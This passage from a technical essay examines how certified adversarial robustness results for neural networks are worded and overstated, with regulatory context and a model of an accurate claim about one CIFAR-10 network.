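| Katz and colleagues | Aircraft collisions | Limits on single outputs of a network in listed flight situations | They leave open whether the advice prevents collisions |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Attacks on systems in use, with altered road signs among the citations | At most 35% error on handwritten digits, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | They call the norm a proxy for changes too small to see |
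| *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* | Changes too small to see | Correct label for 49% of ImageNet test pictures, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | A caption translates the radius into pixel changes |
| *When to Trust AI* | Cars that misread traffic lights and speed limits | Correct label in an ℓp ball (a survey, so no single radius) | It calls decisions safe "informally" if they satisfy a given property |
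| Kaulen and colleagues | Attacks on safety-critical systems such as aircraft advice | Correct label for small photographs, ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 8/255 | They warn near the end that the results may not carry over to other threats |
| Ladner and colleagues, road signs | Altered or partly hidden signs | Same label, ℓ∞ radii from 1 to 15 grey levels | No comparison |
| Ladner and colleagues, power grid | A grid pushed past its limits | Small violations when electricity demand changes slightly | The proposers state that the changes do not exactly match physical laws |
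| Ladner and colleagues, MetaRoom | Moving cameras on indoor robots | Same label, camera movement of 10⁻⁵ metres | The proposers call the radii "tiny" |
| Levy and Perl | A car that fails to brake in time | A method for estimating errors under random changes, with no measured failure rate | They exclude attacks |

### How well the limits reach the reader

In every row but one, the researchers indicate the gap in some way, but some indications are more helpful than others. Kaulen and colleagues mention aircraft in their first paragraph, but all their experiments use photographs or handwritten digits. They mention the limits of the ℓ∞ norm in their discussion, near the end. A reader who stops after the introduction will connect the results with aircraft.

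The caption in the smoothing paper is much more useful because its numbers let a reader check a threat against a radius. An ℓ2 change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. For example, *When to Trust AI* opens with a dashboard picture in which turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. If that pixel starts out black, the change has size 1 in both norms. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 does not cover it, and an ℓ2 certificate covers it only if the radius is larger than 1. The survey also describes the picture as "arguably an artificial example" and adds that the error is potentially unsafe if the car has no fallback, which helps the reader judge how much the example matters.

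The power-grid problems show why readers need to know how a radius was chosen. The size of the change and the tolerated violation were set by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes good test problems for verifiers, but it means the radius reflects what is hard to prove. An engineer who runs a grid would still have to find out how much demand really varies.

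Collins Aerospace describes its problems on aircraft maintenance more carefully than most. It calls the assessment of correctness and robustness "a crucial step" in showing that a network has no unintended functions, which allows that other steps may be needed. It also states that between 2 and 16 of the several hundred sensor readings may change, by 5% to 40%, so an engineer can compare these ranges with the errors of real sensors.

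A familiar name can also mislead. One set of competition problems concerns YOLO, a widely used family of programs that find objects in pictures. The proposers replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one and used pictures of 52 × 52 pixels. The property requires at least one box in the picture to keep predicting the right object. The proposers disclose all this, but the summary "researchers have verified YOLO" leaves it out.

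### Words that promise more than the theorem

In their abstract, Raghunathan and colleagues first describe their certificate as showing that "no attack can force the error to exceed a certain value". They give the limit of 0.1 per pixel two sentences later. The abstract as a whole is accurate, but the first statement is false without the limit, and anyone may quote it alone. A writer can prevent this by putting the limit in the same sentence as "no attack".

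"Safe" causes more trouble because it has both a technical and an everyday meaning. *When to Trust AI* explicitly uses the word to mean satisfying a given property. Kaulen and colleagues use it in their impact statement, where they expect no negative ethical consequences because certified training produces "provably safe neural networks". Their theorems concern labels that stay correct when colour values change by a few levels. A conclusion about ethics requires safety in the everyday sense, which the theorems do not prove. The same paragraph ends two sentences later with the warning about other threat models, which corrects the overstatement.

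The word "provable" can overstate what randomized smoothing guarantees. The introduction of the 2019 paper claims "49% provable top-1 accuracy", while the table beside it is headed "approximate certified accuracy". The table's wording is more exact, because each sampled certificate has a small chance of being false. The paper acknowledges this as the method's one major drawback.

### One figure out of many possible ones

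Even a carefully worded figure depends on which network researchers choose to report. Certified training has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, such as the weight MTL-IBP gives to the error from interval bounds. Researchers usually publish results for one setting. Kaulen and colleagues instead tried 300 settings for each method and radius to find the Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

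Kaulen and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress between methods came from tuning. The 2020 paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, an older method, reported 46.3% ordinary accuracy and 33.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With better settings, the same method reaches 55.1% and 33.8%. Plain interval training reaches 35.35% certified accuracy, about as high as the newest methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

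Their other finding, which matters more to a buyer, concerns the field's common practice of choosing settings by looking at results on the test pictures. Kaulen and colleagues call this "clearly problematic" but did it in their main experiments so that others could compare the results. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with settings chosen on a fifth of the training pictures. At 2/255, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Holding back those pictures may explain part of the loss, since the networks may have had fewer to learn from.

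If a verifier proves that a network keeps its label around a test picture, that proof holds however researchers chose the settings. But the percentage is meant to estimate how the network will do on new pictures, and it comes out too high when researchers pick the network that happened to do best on the test pictures.

### The charge of security theater

In a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than actual security. Security theater refers to measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

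They argue that the terms "guarantee" and "certified defense" suggest that a model is secure in general. Researchers also tend to describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is correct only if the picture is unaltered and the network has labelled it correctly. A company that believes these descriptions may see no need for other protection, and an attacker can then exploit weaknesses the certificate doesn't cover.

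Part of this rests on their theorems about certified wrong answers and about attackers who work in another norm. The part about people's behaviour rests mostly on a comparison with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Cullen and colleagues cite a concern from that field that companies could turn privacy guarantees into advertising. The comparison is a good one, because randomized smoothing partly grew out of differential privacy (an earlier version was called PixelDP), and in both fields the strength of the guarantee depends on a number that a headline can easily omit.

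Cullen and colleagues draw a comparison, but they report no case of a company that relied on a certificate and dropped another safeguard, and no experiment on how engineers understand certificates. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the same certificate to two groups of engineers, once as "certified robust" and once with its norm, radius and share of images certified, and ask which other protections they would keep. Cullen and colleagues cite similar studies on privacy, which examined how people's expectations shape their habits and how explanations affect their confidence.

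They answer two objections. The first is that even incomplete security is worth having. They agree, but add that overconfidence could slow further work on the model. The second is that certificates are still a research topic for specialists, so ease of use can come later. They reply that specialists also need to know the limits, and that managers and customers without the technical background will misread a certificate without a clear explanation.

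Both replies concern how people describe certificates, so better descriptions would largely answer them. Cullen and colleagues seem to accept this, since they describe their paper as a call to arms for researchers in the field and propose improvements. They want certificate papers to report computing time, memory and how well the work divides among processors, so that a buyer can compare methods. They also want radii put in context, because a radius of 2 could take in every other picture in a dataset or none of them. Reporting the distance to the nearest picture with a different label would show which.

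These critics of loose wording overstate in places too, so readers should expect the same from enthusiasts. They argue that the only reliable information a certificate can currently provide is its absence. But a certificate can be missing simply because the verifier ran out of time, and they concede on the same page that a certificate does guarantee a constant answer if the attacker stays within its radius. They also call the radius a reliable proxy for an attacker's cost in one passage and deny that it measures an attacker's effort in another.

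### What rules and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. A norm-ball proof covers some adversarial examples but not tampering, so it cannot satisfy the article on its own. According to Levy and Perl, neither Article 15 nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form the evidence must take. They also report legal scholars' criticism that providers largely certify themselves.

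As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A provider should check the amended text for the date that applies to its product.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing standards that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 already covers the use of formal methods to assess neural network robustness. Such a standard can help an engineer state and prove a property correctly, but the choice of inputs and radius still has to be based on how people will use the product.

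The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Cullen and colleagues point out that this framework and ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, both treat risk as something an organisation has to monitor continuously. A proof computed once, before release, could be one record in that process.

### A statistical certificate for regulators

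Levy and Perl consider it a serious gap that no major set of rules defines acceptable risk as a number. In April 2026 they proposed a procedure with two stages. First, a public authority decides how often a system may fail (δ) and which changes to its inputs it must tolerate (ε). Then the developer shows that the failure rate is below δ, using a method called RoMA:

1. Take a picture that the network labels correctly and make many randomly altered copies within ε.
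2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Test whether these numbers follow a bell curve. If they do not, apply a standard transformation and test again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how likely it is that a random change pushes a wrong label over a set threshold.

An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures of one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

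The proposed method needs no access to the network's parameters, so a regulator could apply it to a product whose maker keeps them secret. The authority has to publish δ and ε in advance, and anyone can repeat the test and refute the certificate. But RoMA measures robustness to random changes, and Levy and Perl state that it makes no claim about attacks. The two-neuron network from the section on bounding neurons shows how large the difference can be. In the ball of radius 0.16 around (0.5, 0.3), the network gives the wrong answer only where the second input is below 0.15. A random change lands there about 3% of the time, while an attacker who knows the network succeeds every time.

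Very low failure rates are a further difficulty. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and set δ at one in a billion per hour, as for aircraft. They do not report a measured rate for any real system. The margin in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n samples is likely to fall from the true value. To bring the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, n has to be at least

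ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

At a million pictures per second, this would take about 73,000 years. The developer would also have to convert a failure rate per picture into a rate per hour, and a camera takes thousands of pictures in an hour.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much higher failure rates. On small aircraft networks, its estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with random typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough to compare two products, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow region where the network fails badly, and that an unsafe system would then be certified.

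None of these rules or proposals treats a norm-ball proof as sufficient. The Act does not specify what form the evidence must take, and the statistical proposal replaces the proof with a different kind of measurement. A provider can include a norm-ball proof in its evidence, but it has to explain which part of the requirement the proof meets.

### The strongest true sentence about one network

Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. From the details that Ladner and colleagues give, one can write this:

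> The verifier α,β-CROWN, in its standard configuration and with at most 1,000 seconds per picture, certified this CNN-7 network on 3,549 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. For each of these pictures, it reported that the network, computed in exact arithmetic, gives the correct label to every copy in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 8/255 of the full range.

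The sentence is long because each part prevents a misunderstanding. It uses "reported" because no separate program has checked the proofs, and α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result in the 2026 competition. Someone who records the proofs and has them checked could write "proved" instead.

The wording includes "exact arithmetic" because a phone or a car rounds numbers when it runs the network. The verifier may round too. α,β-CROWN can calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and Ladner and colleagues do not state which Kaulen used. Rounding inside the verifier could in principle produce a false proof, which is another reason to include the word "reported". The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, so a second run with such a program would strengthen the claim.

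"Correct" means matching the label that people gave the original picture. Using that label assumes that a change of eight levels doesn't alter what the picture shows, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10.

An honest report would add the other results. The network mislabelled 4,281 unaltered pictures. For at least 2,036 of the pictures the network labelled correctly, the verifier found that it mislabels an altered copy within the radius. The verifier reached no decision on 134.

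Shorter versions are tempting, and most of them go wrong:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The network resists 35% of attacks." | The 35% is a share of pictures. Around a certified picture, every attack within the radius fails. |
| "The network is verified at 8/255." | This suggests that the proof covers every picture. |
| "62% of the network's correct answers are certified." | This is true (3,549 of 5,719) but hides the 4,281 wrong answers. |
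| "The network is up to 36.83% robust." | This counts the undecided pictures as robust. |
| "35% of new pictures will be certified." | This assumes that new pictures resemble the test set and that nobody used the test set to choose the settings. |

If the claim must be short, "correct and certified on 35% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, for changes of up to 8 levels in 255 per colour value" keeps the essentials.

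A claim about randomized smoothing needs different details. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives them for one of its CIFAR-10 experiments: noise of σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies to choose a label, 10,000 to count its votes, a failure probability of 0.001 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. These settings imply that a picture gets a certificate only if the lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote is at least 84%. A claim that matches the proof would name the smoothed classifier, since the base network has no certificate, and would state that each picture's certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being false.

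For a network trained with interval and linear bounds, the same paper tests 14 radii from 0 to 16/255 and records the largest radius at which each picture is certified. Publishing results at several radii lets readers look up the one that fits their own attacker instead of accepting the researchers' choice.

### Before anyone writes "safe against manipulated images"

This claim is false for Kaulen's network, which mislabels at least 6,317 of the 10,000 test pictures, either unaltered or after some change of at most eight levels.

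Suppose a later network is correct and certified on 9,900 of the 10,000 pictures at the same radius, and a company wants to use it to keep banned pictures off a website. The company would need more evidence on several points.

The company would need test pictures that represent what people upload. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, such as ships and frogs, and no banned pictures. The company would have to collect a fresh sample of banned pictures, keep it away from the people who choose the training settings, and run the verifier on it. If 9,900 out of 10,000 again receive a correct certificate, the true share for such pictures is probably between 98.8% and 99.2%.

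The guarantee also depends on how the website shrinks pictures. A certificate covers the small picture that the network receives, but the attacker alters the large one. If the website shrinks pictures by plain averaging, changing the large picture by at most eight levels changes the small one by at most eight, so the guarantee carries over. Some common methods sharpen the result by giving certain pixels negative weights. For example, with weights of 1.1 and −0.1, raising the first pixel by eight levels and lowering the second by eight changes the result by 9.6, which is outside the certified ball. The company should also check that the network on its servers has the same parameters and arithmetic as the one it verified.

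Most people who want to get a banned picture past a filter will crop it, mirror it, add a caption or photograph it from a screen, rather than restrict themselves to eight levels. The company could seek certificates for some changes of this kind, such as small rotations or a patch of limited size. It can only test the filter against the rest, and it should report those results as test results.

Finally, before calling the system "safe", somebody has to decide how many banned pictures may get through and what happens to those that do. If users try to upload 100,000 banned pictures a day and 1% of them lack a certificate, the company has no guarantee for 1,000 pictures a day. Users can also keep trying pictures until one gets through, so the average rate does not limit what a determined user can achieve. The company therefore needs to limit repeated attempts, have people review reports, and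 record what got through.

Even with this evidence, the company could not write "safe against manipulated images" without explaining the phrase. It could write: "If a user alters each colour value of a typical banned picture by at most eight levels, our filter will still recognise it in about 99% of cases. We have tested the filter against cropping, mirroring and captions but have no guarantee for them, and our staff review every picture that users report."
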